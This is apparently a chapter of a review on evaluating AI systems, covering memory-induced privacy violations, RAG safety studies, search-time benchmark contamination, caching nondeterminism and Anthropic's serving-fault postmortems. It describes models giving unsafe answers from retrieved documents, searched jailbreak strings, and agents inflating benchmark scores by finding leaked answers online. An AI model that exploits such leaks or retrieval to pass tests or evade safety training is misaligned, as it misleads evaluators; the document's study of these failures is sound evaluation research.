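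The judge is a bigger problem because it reports too many violations. A human reviewer checked 855 pairs of answers, of which the automated procedure had labelled 161 as memory-induced violations. The reviewer agreed with only 81 of those labels. For the registrar's office, fewer than a third were right. The judge often flagged normal office work, and sometimes reported that the agent had revealed a name that its answer never mentioned. The procedure caught every memory-induced violation that the reviewer found, so Al-Tawaha and colleagues treat q as an upper bound.

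They argue that these errors raise the whole curve equally and so cannot create an upward trend, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Among the answers that the reviewer considered safe, the judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 (4.5%) without memory and 112 of 678 (16.5%) with it. Since the judge wrongly flags more answers when it sees retrieved material, it may well wrongly flag still more as that material includes more of other people's details. Checking the judge separately at each value of ℓ would show whether it does.

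The reviewer's own labels still show a substantial effect of memory. In the same 855 pairs, the reviewer found 83 unsafe answers without memory and 177 with it. The rise with exposure also appears on Enron, where the judge made few mistakes, and in the credential tests, which had no judge. The direction of the result is therefore credible, but the heights of the synthetic curves may be inaccurate.

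The paper is also unclear about whether the no-memory baseline is required. The main text counts a violation as memory-induced only if the assistant answers safely without memory, but an appendix describes this comparison as an optional check "when computationally feasible". Anyone who repeats the study should require it, since the Enron result shows what happens without it.

### Predicting a violation before the answer

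By this definition, a memory-induced violation can happen only if the agent has retrieved something unsuitable, so software can check for unsuitable material before the model writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in the incoming message with those in the retrieved items, and also considers signals such as the items' age and similarity score. If the monitor predicts a violation, the system can remove the suspect items, answer without memory or send the request for verification.

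The monitor caught 97.0% of the labelled violations in the medical practice and 98.4% in the registrar's office. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, were much lower, at 0.692 and 0.573. Calculating from these averages, we estimate that only about 54% of the alarms in the medical practice and 40% in the registrar's office were correct. The labels came from the same error-prone judge, so the monitor may partly have learned to predict the judge's false accusations. If used as a filter, it would often withhold memory the assistant could have used safely. It is better suited to diagnosis, because an evaluator can record how often the agent retrieves unsuitable material separately from how often the model misuses it.

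### Research agents that keep their experience

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, measured the benefit of memory for agents that build machine-learning models. Each agent works through a sequence of three to five related tasks, such as forecasting electricity demand and then the output of solar panels. In the stateful version, the agent continues the same session and keeps its files, code and earlier results, while in the reset version it starts every task with a new session and an empty workspace. Both versions use the same model, data and time limit, normally 30 minutes a task.

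This side-by-side design, introduced in the first section, also avoids the Enron problem because both versions attempt the same tasks. The first task in each sequence doesn't count because neither version has any experience yet, which leaves 32 tasks per agent in nine families.

Qin and colleagues convert every result to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtract the reset score from the stateful one. They compare the final solution, the first valid solution and search efficiency, which is the best score so far averaged over the whole time limit. Suppose the limit is 30 minutes and two agents go from 0 to 80 and stay there, one after 6 minutes and the other after 15. Their search efficiencies are 80 × 24/30 = 64 and 80 × 15/30 = 40, although their final solutions are equally good.

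| Agent | Gain in final solution | Gain in first solution | Gain in search efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +0.4 | +1.8 | +21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.9 | +1.3 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8 | −1.0 | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.2 | +3.0 | +3.0 |

Keeping state made all five agents more efficient on average, but it substantially improved the final solution only for Sonnet 4.6. The stateful agents' best solutions were on average 24.0 points ahead a quarter of the way through the time limit, but only 1.2 points ahead at the deadline. Most of the gain came from reaching a valid solution sooner. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution after 9.5 minutes with state and 18.7 minutes without. When Qin and colleagues measured time from each run's first valid solution, only Sonnet kept a clear advantage.

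The smaller efficiency gains may be noise, because most comparisons use only one pair of runs. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its efficiency gain varied by up to 7.14 points. They call this variation small relative to the overall effects. It is small compared with the gains of Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6, but larger than Sol's own average gain.

We also can't tell from a positive gain which part of the state produced it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that a stateful condition may combine conversation history, tool state and external memory. Qin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of written lessons on one sequence of energy forecasting tasks. Every task began in a new session, and the agent received lessons from earlier tasks in the sequence, lessons from unrelated tasks, or none. Compared with no lessons, relevant lessons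 improved Sonnet's final solutions by 14.7 points and irrelevant ones by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8 points. With only four tasks per agent, these results are weak evidence, but they give no sign that the relevance of the lessons improved the final result.

Sometimes a lesson made later results worse. On its first task in one sequence, Opus 5 started a large experiment, ran out of time and submitted nothing. It then wrote a rule to submit something valid within about three minutes. It followed the rule on a later task, but tried only two solutions and scored 0.978 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The reset agent tried eight and scored 0.998. Other programs were competing for the same computer during this sequence, so memory may not be the whole cause.

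More experience does not necessarily bring more benefit, either. On the synthetic tasks, most agents' advantage was larger later in the sequence than at the start. But when Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 two, four or six earlier tasks before the same weather forecast, its search efficiency was 1.8, 3.6 and 31.4 points lower than after a fresh start. Each figure comes from one run.

Other work suggests that storing more is not enough. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found that leaving the history in the prompt worked better than systems designed to manage memory. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which a model repeatedly condensed its own text memory. The memory helped at first, but after enough rounds the agent did worse than with no memory.

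### An assistant in its third month

A test with an empty memory fairly represents how an assistant behaves on its first day. It can reveal faults that don't depend on history, whether in the model, the system prompt or the filters, and many of these will still be there in the third month. It also provides the baseline needed to attribute a later failure to memory. Every developer can reproduce an empty memory, which makes it a simple condition for comparing models.

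As with a shared harness, though, the gap between two models can depend on how much memory they are tested with. In the credential tests, Haiku 4.5's performance deteriorated faster than Opus 4.6's as the researchers added memory.

An empty-memory test cannot show how often the assistant will confuse two patients, repeat an outdated promise or follow a careless note it wrote. No correction factor can turn the test's results into an estimate of these errors, because the effect of memory varies with the type of memory, the model and the platform. It is even uncertain whether memory will improve or worsen performance. Qin and colleagues' agents usually got started faster with experience, but some also kept applying bad lessons.

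Memory can affect an assistant's answers well before three months of use. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models fixed sets of stored facts about a user, averaging about ten, a number that could easily accumulate in the first week. The median model brought irrelevant personal facts into its answer in 53% of the cases designed to test for this. In another set, it let the user's stored beliefs bias an answer that should have been neutral in 97% of cases. The researchers had searched for cases that provoke such failures, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

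A short history can also mislead a buyer choosing between memory systems. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, tested five designs on the invented emails and chats of six fictional users. After three weeks of history, a compact memory that discards older entries to stay within a fixed size answered 96% of questions about early facts correctly. After nine weeks it answered 72% correctly, and a design that keeps facts linked to their sources had overtaken it in overall accuracy, with 90%. The same reversal appeared for all six users when a judge from another model family marked the answers again. Spencer works alone and has released a software library based on the design that performed best, so independent replication would be valuable. Still, his explanation that the compact memory had not yet had to discard much by the third week is plausible.

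Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that safety tests of stateful systems should follow whole courses of interaction rather than single turns. A series of frozen snapshots is a practical compromise. To make a claim about the third month, an evaluator could load snapshots from several users' histories at several stages and send each the same probes with and without memory. Some probes should need the memory for a good answer, as a fifth of the *PersistBench* cases do. Otherwise an assistant that ignores its memory would get a perfect safety score. (The same design would suit a document collection that grows during use. Whether deleting a harmful memory undoes its effects is a separate question.)

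The evaluator should state the size of each snapshot in interactions or stored entries, because three months of use can produce different amounts of memory. The Enron mailbox averaged about 93 emails a month, so its owner's assistant would have processed roughly 280 emails in three months. If the simulated medical practice's 4,000 interactions represent a year, its assistant would have processed about 1,000 interactions in the same period.

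## Retrieval stores and what they add to a model

Unlike an assistant's memory store, a retrieval store usually holds documents that other people wrote, such as a company's manuals or a copy of Wikipedia, and it can change even the first answer. Developers call the combination of model and store retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It gives the model current or private information without retraining, and the model tends to make up fewer facts.

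### From question to prompt

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often a paragraph long. An embedding model, a separate neural network, then turns each passage into a vector (a long list of numbers), so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. An index stores the vectors for fast searching.

When a question q arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector as well. The software compares this vector u with the vector v of each candidate passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

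score = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A ranker, often another model, may then reorder the best candidates. The system keeps the top k passages, D, and pastes them into the prompt. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the response as

r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q),

where G is the model, i is an instruction such as "use only these documents", and ⊕ joins the pieces into one text.

Five parts of the retrieval path can change while the model stays the same: the documents, the index, the embedding model, the ranker and the number of passages retrieved (k). A new document can push an old one out of the top k. If the software splits a document at a different point, it may separate a rule from its exception. A new embedding model requires a new index, because vectors from different embedding models aren't comparable. A larger k brings in weaker matches.

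### The same models with and without documents

An and colleagues tested whether safe models give safe answers when they work from safe documents, using eleven models and 5,592 harmful questions. They split the June 2024 English Wikipedia into about 20 million paragraphs and retrieved five for each question with BM25, an older method that matches words and so needs no embedding model. Each model answered once without documents and once with an instruction to use only the documents. A third condition, which also allowed the model's own knowledge, gave nearly the same results as the second. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers.

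Eight of the eleven models became much less safe. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the unsafe answers spread from 7 of the 16 risk categories to all 16. Harmful documents explain only part of the change, since just 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer to the question. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
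|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Safe documents were not enough to keep answers safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers at the same rate without documents. With safe documents, Llama-3-8B's rate was about eleven times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference that a test without retrieval would have missed.

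Gemma-7B looks like a safe exception partly because it was bad at finding answers in documents. It refused 22.2% of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages it received.

When An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents, they saw two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous material from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents. Even one document could change a model's behaviour, and adding more tended to make it worse.

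There are two reasons for caution. The researchers counted a document as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed, so some of the "safe" sets may have contained harmful material. They also changed the instruction along with the documents, and asking a model to summarise sources may itself make it less likely to refuse. The researchers suspect that something close to this happened.

Retrieval can also make an attack fail. An and colleagues used automated search to find text strings that made Llama-3-8B comply with harmful questions when added to them. Most of these strings stopped working once the model was given documents. Strings designed with the documents in place worked better, but adding them to the question changed which passages the system retrieved, which made the attacks less effective again. A safety test without retrieval can therefore overstate or understate the risk of a system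 that uses it.

### Later tests of safe documents

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with five models, four benchmarks and three agents that searched Wikipedia or the web. Without added safety instructions, the agents refused less often than the plain model in all 60 comparisons. But the agents ran in frameworks that the plain models did not use, so retrieval was not the only change. Yu and colleagues also claim that the effect hardly depends on what the agent retrieves, but later work contradicts this.

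Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, saved real web pages so that every model received identical text. Even pages that warned against a harmful act raised compliance with requests for it by an average of 25% compared with no retrieval. Answers averaged 2.66 on a five-point scale of harm when the model fetched the page with a tool while handling the harmful request, and 2.47 when the same text was part of the prompt.

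The best-controlled of these comparisons gives a more mixed answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves, which removes the quality of the search as a factor. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions:

- no documents;
- Wikipedia articles that included the answer;
- articles on the same topic without the answer;
- random harmless articles.

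All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the answer, and least often when the documents were random articles. Extra text alone therefore doesn't seem to make a model unsafe, although some of the safe responses with random articles were reports that the documents lacked the answer rather than refusals. With on-topic articles, three models were about as safe as with no documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and only Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly less safe. In one case, Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. When given related articles, it noted that they did not contain the answer, then supplied steps from its own knowledge.

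This is only a partial replication of the 2025 result. The two studies have no model in common and use different kinds of questions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser wrote questions about facts in particular articles, which a small model may not know without the article. Many questions in the earlier study were general requests that a model could answer from memory once it complied. That might explain why safe documents did more damage in the earlier study, though nobody has tested this explanation.

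Whether safe documents are enough therefore depends on the model, and a model that is safe without retrieval may not be safe with it. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe with on-topic or answer-bearing ones. Anyone choosing a model for a document assistant should test it with documents like those it will use.

### Answers that agents find on the web

Retrieval can also make a system look more capable than it is. If test questions and their answers are online, an agent with web access may find them during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI named this search-time contamination in 2025. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three kinds.

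| Kind of leakage | What the agent finds | How the researchers detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A link to a benchmark's files or an exam site | Patterns in web addresses |
| Question context | The question's wording or source, without the answer | Longest stretch of text shared with the question, relative to its length |
| Explicit answer | The question together with its correct answer | A language model that read the page |

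The first kind is weak evidence because the address patterns include all of GitHub and the words "test" and "quiz", which match many harmless links. The answer detector is better. On a sample that people had labelled, it found 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

Wang and colleagues mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches they could inspect, on 6,803 questions from six medical and scientific benchmarks. All six had some leakage. The agent found explicit answers to 507 of 2,089 MedMCQA questions (24%), which come from Indian medical entrance exams. It found them for only 3 of 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a newer and harder benchmark.

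An agent that found the answer usually gave it. From the published percentages, we calculate that Tongyi was right on about 95% of the leaked MedMCQA questions and 85% of the others. This correlation does not tell us how much the leaks raised the score. The inflation is

f × (a − b),

where f is the share of questions with a leak, a is the agent's accuracy on them, and b is the accuracy it would have had on those same questions without the leak. The logs give f and a, but not b. If b were 85%, as on the other questions, leaks would have added about 2.5 points to the MedMCQA score. If b were 72%, the agent's overall score with search switched off, they would have added 5.4 points. And if the agent would have missed every leaked question, they added 23.

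Wang and colleagues assume that the groups they compare are equally difficult, but there is little reason to expect this. Websites may copy standard, easy questions more often. An agent may also search longer when a question is hard, giving it more chances to come across the answer, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

Their results from Google's Gemini Deep Research show that frequent leakage doesn't always inflate a score much. The system visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

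The paper's headline figure, inflation of "up to 4%", seems to have the same problem. On the HLE questions, Tongyi scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on those without suspicious links, but these are different sets of questions. The detected answer leaks affected three questions and added at most 2 points, assuming Tongyi would have missed all three without them.

Evidence from within a run is stronger. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later. Leaks clearly change answers, but the researchers counted a step with no answer yet as wrong, and the agent might have reached the right answer later without the leak.

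### Blocking the leaks and asking again

Repeating the same questions with the leak removed gives a direct estimate of b. Han, Mankikar and colleagues did this with three Perplexity search agents in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. On about 3% of questions, the agents had found copies of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%, which is around half a percentage point over the whole benchmark. This is probably an underestimate, because other sites may have carried the same answers.

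In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (October 2026) reported larger effects for some agents. Their filters block dataset pages, code repositories and any address or search query containing a benchmark's name. The comparison uses BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online.

| Agent | Runs with leakage | Accuracy on those questions, unfiltered | Filtered | Drop in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
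| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 points |

The filtered scores, which estimate b, range from 46.5% to 76.2%. No single correction would suit all five agents. They rank in the same order with and without filters, but the gaps between them change. Apodex-mini was less than one point ahead of Agents-A1 without filters and nearly six points ahead with them. Pang and colleagues also rank their own model on this benchmark, so an outside check would be useful.

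### Freezing the corpus

With a private corpus, an evaluator can prevent changes between runs by copying the documents and the index, and can record a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. If two laboratories have matching hashes and use the same embedding model, ranker and k, the same question should retrieve the same passages, apart from small numerical differences. If the system can write to the store during the test, the store needs a reset or a snapshot, as do memories the system writes itself.

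A matching hash doesn't show whether a corpus is suitable for a test. Wang and colleagues found no leaks when they tested Valyu, a research agent that searches selected sources, on 100 MedQA questions. They then tested it on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the same medical abstracts that Valyu can search. The agent found leaked answers for 65 of 100 questions according to the paper's appendix, but 78% according to its main text. Evaluators should therefore search a corpus for their test questions before freezing it.

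Testers cannot keep the live web fixed, because page owners edit their pages and search companies change their rankings without telling them. Evaluations also change the web. Han and colleagues asked for the removal of several copies of HLE and warn that this may affect anyone who repeats their study. They add that publishing an agent's search logs, which auditors need, can spread the questions further. Agents may also leave traces on public sites. Saving every page an agent visits records that run, but another agent would make different searches and need pages that nobody saved.

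Wang and colleagues recommend an isolated search sandbox, a fixed collection that every agent must use. This seems right for comparing models, with the same reservation as for a shared harness. A sandbox leaves out much of what makes web research difficult, including recent news, vanished pages and rankings that favour poor sources. None of the studies here measured how much realism is lost. An evaluator could find out by writing questions that are not yet online and giving them to the same agents in the sandbox and on the live web. If the agents rank in the same order, the sandbox is probably good enough for ranking them, even if the scores differ.

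Filters preserve more realism, but they miss leaks that nobody has listed. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. A filter that blocked one mathematics competition by name would leave its sequel available, and a gold-medal entry in the sequel reuses code from the first competition's winner. The paper's benchmark instead fixes the permitted sources in advance and excludes anything the test tasks could have influenced.

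Broader filters catch more leaks but remove more legitimate material. Blocking GitHub, for example, also hides documentation that an ordinary user could read. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before a benchmark's release, scores on HLE fell. The drop may have come partly from losing leaked answers and partly from losing useful newer pages. For a claim about a product that searches the web, the most informative report would give dated scores from the live web with and without filters, as Pang and colleagues do.

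Filters and sandboxes cannot remove what a model already knows. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without access to the web or local files. They attribute this to broad knowledge acquired in training, which may include the benchmark's own answers. An evaluator can still identify these questions by running the model with search switched off, and then report separately on the questions the agent had to look up.

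## Caches and serving settings behind an unchanged model

Freezing the documents and blocking the leaks keeps the contents of the prompt constant. The answer also depends on the serving software, which spreads requests over many machines, reuses earlier work and picks each token from the model's probabilities. Testers mostly give this software little attention, although faults in it made several of Anthropic's Claude models worse for some users in August and September 2025, and Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem.

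### Three kinds of cache

Developers use the word "cache" for at least three things, with very different consequences for a test.

The KV cache from one prompt can be reused for another that begins with the same tokens, because each token in a chatbot's model attends only to the tokens before it. If two prompts share their first 4,000 tokens, the computation for those tokens is the same whatever follows. Providers call this reuse prompt caching or prefix caching, and they pass on some of the savings. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) mentions that OpenAI discounts cached input by 90% for its GPT-5 models.

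A response cache stores a finished answer and returns it when the same request comes again, without running the model. Some also return a stored answer when a new prompt has a similar meaning.

An application cache is part of the harness. It might hold a web page that a tool fetched an hour ago, or a shortened version of the conversation. The model still runs, but on different text than it would receive without the cache.

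| Cache | Effect on the answer | When an evaluator must count it |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache | None in exact arithmetic, small numerical differences in practice | When the claim concerns speed, cost or exact repetition, or when runs have a time limit |
| Response cache | Replaces a new answer with an old one | Whenever a test repeats a question or asks similar ones |
| Application cache | Changes what the model reads | Always, unless every run starts with the same contents |

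A response cache can ruin a test even when every answer looks normal. Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time, and the test counts the task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Five independent attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If a cache answers the last four by repeating the first answer, the probability is only 30%. A cache that matches prompts by meaning is worse, because it may answer a reworded attack with the refusal it stored for the original. Most evaluations should therefore run with response caches off, unless they test a product that uses one, since cached answers are what its customers get.

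### Rounding, batches and temperature zero

The KV cache would be harmless if computers did exact arithmetic, but they keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 still gives 1230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI developer Thinking Machines, uses this to explain the long-standing puzzle of why a model can answer the same prompt differently at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same text. The company sent an open Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different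 answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

Thinking Machines shows that the answer to a request can depend on how many other people are using the service. The server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the software splits up its sums. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server repeats itself exactly, so the popular explanation that the many cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order is mostly wrong. When the company replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in a fixed order at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version of these routines took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26.

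KV caches can cause the same problem. Suppose the software adds in blocks of 32 tokens, and a prompt has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. Some software processes the two parts separately, using three blocks for the first and two for the second. Without the cache, the same 128 tokens fill exactly four blocks. The different grouping changes the rounding, which occasionally changes which token ranks highest. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found something similar in OpenAI's embedding model. When the response time indicated a cache hit, the model usually returned a slightly different vector, with each coordinate differing by about 0.0001 or less. They suspect that the cache stores numbers at lower precision, but they couldn't inspect it to check.

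None of this shows that scores change. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of the Feynman sentence are true. Such differences would rarely change the grade of a short factual answer, and an evaluator can reasonably treat them as chance and average over them. They matter more for agents, because one different token can become a different command and change everything after it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Rounding is probably only part of the cause, because agents' environments vary too.

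The choice of inference engine (the program that runs the weights) can affect results more than rounding differences between requests. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reports that changing only the software routine for attention altered the text of the answers to between 39% and 55% of prompts. Verma also cites a study by Pape and colleagues that changed the engine but kept the weights, prompts, precision and hardware the same. One model's accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 points across five engines, and the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safety training) varied by 8.9 points. Some of this variation came from default settings that a careful tester could have aligned. Repeating the test on the same engine would not average out such differences.

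### Caches shared between customers

Evaluators who use a commercial service share machines with other customers. Gu and colleagues tested whether they also share caches. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and timed the first token of the reply. Nobody else would have sent those letters, so a consistently faster reply meant that the second account was benefiting from a cache created by the first account's request.

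In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of 17 providers, and at seven of those they found a cache shared among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for its embedding model; its chat model shared a cache within an organisation, as OpenAI's documentation said. Eight is a minimum, because the timing test missed caching at DeepSeek, which openly offered it and reported cache hits. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the results.

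Fahey's later tests, in November and December 2025, suggest that the fixes work unless requests go through an intermediary. He found no cache sharing between accounts when he used OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly. He then used OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers under its own credentials, so that all its customers look like one organisation to the provider. Groq's responses showed a 100% cache hit rate across accounts, and the timing data showed clear sharing at Fireworks. For OpenAI the hit rate was 4.8%, or about 12 requests in 250. That is far below Fahey's detection threshold of 50%, but a match of almost 3,900 random letters is hard to explain as coincidence. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys.

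A shared KV cache poses little risk to most scores. The server reuses stored computation only for text that the tester has also sent, so another user's prompt can't add text to a test. Privacy is a more serious concern, because someone who guesses the opening of a secret test question could check whether anyone has recently submitted it. Recovering an unknown prompt is much harder, and Gu and colleagues couldn't do it in practice.

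Caching can still affect results when a harness limits agents by elapsed time. The documentation of Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for AI developers, lists repeated evaluation prompts among the workloads that benefit most from prefix caching. The first run in a batch has to process the long common instructions from scratch, and later runs find them in the cache. If every run stops after 30 minutes, the later ones get slightly more working time. An evaluator can easily remove this carryover by sending the common text once before the test, or by giving each run a separate cache, which Weights & Biases has a setting for.

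### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults, each in a different part of the software that serves Claude. It is unusually detailed for a company's account of its own failures. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells it through its own interface and those of Amazon and Google.

The earliest fault was in routing. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming feature, a context window of a million tokens. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests, for reasons the postmortem doesn't explain. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. About 30%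 of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

Routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the server that had handled the first. Some users therefore got bad answers repeatedly, while others saw nothing wrong. The server assignment is part of the state s from the first section, because it is set in an early step of a run and carries over to later steps.

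The next fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests it affected.

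The remaining fault was in token selection, and it began as a rounding problem. Before drawing a token, the software finds the most probable candidates and discards the very improbable ones. Parts of this calculation ran at 16-bit precision and parts at 32-bit, and sometimes they gave different answers about which token was most probable, so the software dropped the best one. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a worse bug. A shortcut for finding the top candidates, called approximate top-k, sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations. Switching on debugging tools could make the bug disappear. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5, found user reports consistent with it on Opus 3, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

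This bug shows that differences between batches are not always harmless. On Anthropic's servers, batch size could affect whether the best token was available, whereas in the Feynman experiment it only affected which of two good continuations the model produced.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial on a small group of users. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can succeed despite a corrupted token. The evaluations were noisy, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

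Simple arithmetic suggests that ordinary benchmarks had little chance. If a fault affects a share f of requests and lowers success on those by d, the average score falls by

f × d.

If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by less than one point even if all of them failed. On a test of 1,000 questions with a success rate near 80%, chance alone moves the score by about 2.5 points in either direction. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, a loss of 10 points on each would lower the average by only 1.6. The 10 points are an assumption, because Anthropic hasn't published the actual loss. A larger benchmark would help, but looking for the fault itself is better. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one. It also promised to run quality evaluations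 continuously on the production systems, because a test on a separate, working server can't detect a routing error.

Two outside evaluators who tested Sonnet 4 on the afternoon of 31 August could have used the same model name and reached systems of different quality. On Amazon's service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests, and the output corruption never affected the Amazon or Google versions. The record of any test through a commercial interface should therefore include the date and the access route. The developer has to supply the remaining details, because nobody outside could have seen which server answered.

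### The Claude Code decline of spring 2026

The 2025 faults were below the interface that developers use. In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse, but this time the causes were in the product built on top of that interface. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three changes.

| Change | In force | Part of the scheme | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
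| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | c | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests |
| Older reasoning deleted on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | s | No score published |
| System prompt limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | c | 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Claude sometimes thought for so long at the high setting that the program seemed frozen. Users could change it back, but most kept the default. A score obtained at high effort would still have been accurate for that setting, but it would no longer have described what most customers were using.

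The bug that deleted reasoning shows how a harmless cache can lead to a harmful one. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. After an hour without activity, the session's KV cache has expired, so the server must process the whole conversation again. To save customers money, Anthropic meant to remove old reasoning once at that point, but the program kept removing it at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also made later requests miss the KV cache, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits so quickly.

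The bug discarded reasoning by accident, and only in sessions left idle for an hour, whereas ARC Prize's Standard harness, described in the section on ARC-AGI-3, did so by design. Automated tests usually run without long pauses, so they would seldom trigger the bug. Anthropic did not catch it in code reviews, automated tests or its own staff's use of the product. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug even harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

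The new system prompt set Claude a limit of 25 words between tool calls and, unless a task needed more, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. The 3% drop appeared in one evaluation only when Anthropic removed the prompt line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations. With enough evaluations, one score is likely to fall by chance, but this one fell for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so chance is a less convincing explanation. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the prompt and to roll changes out more gradually.

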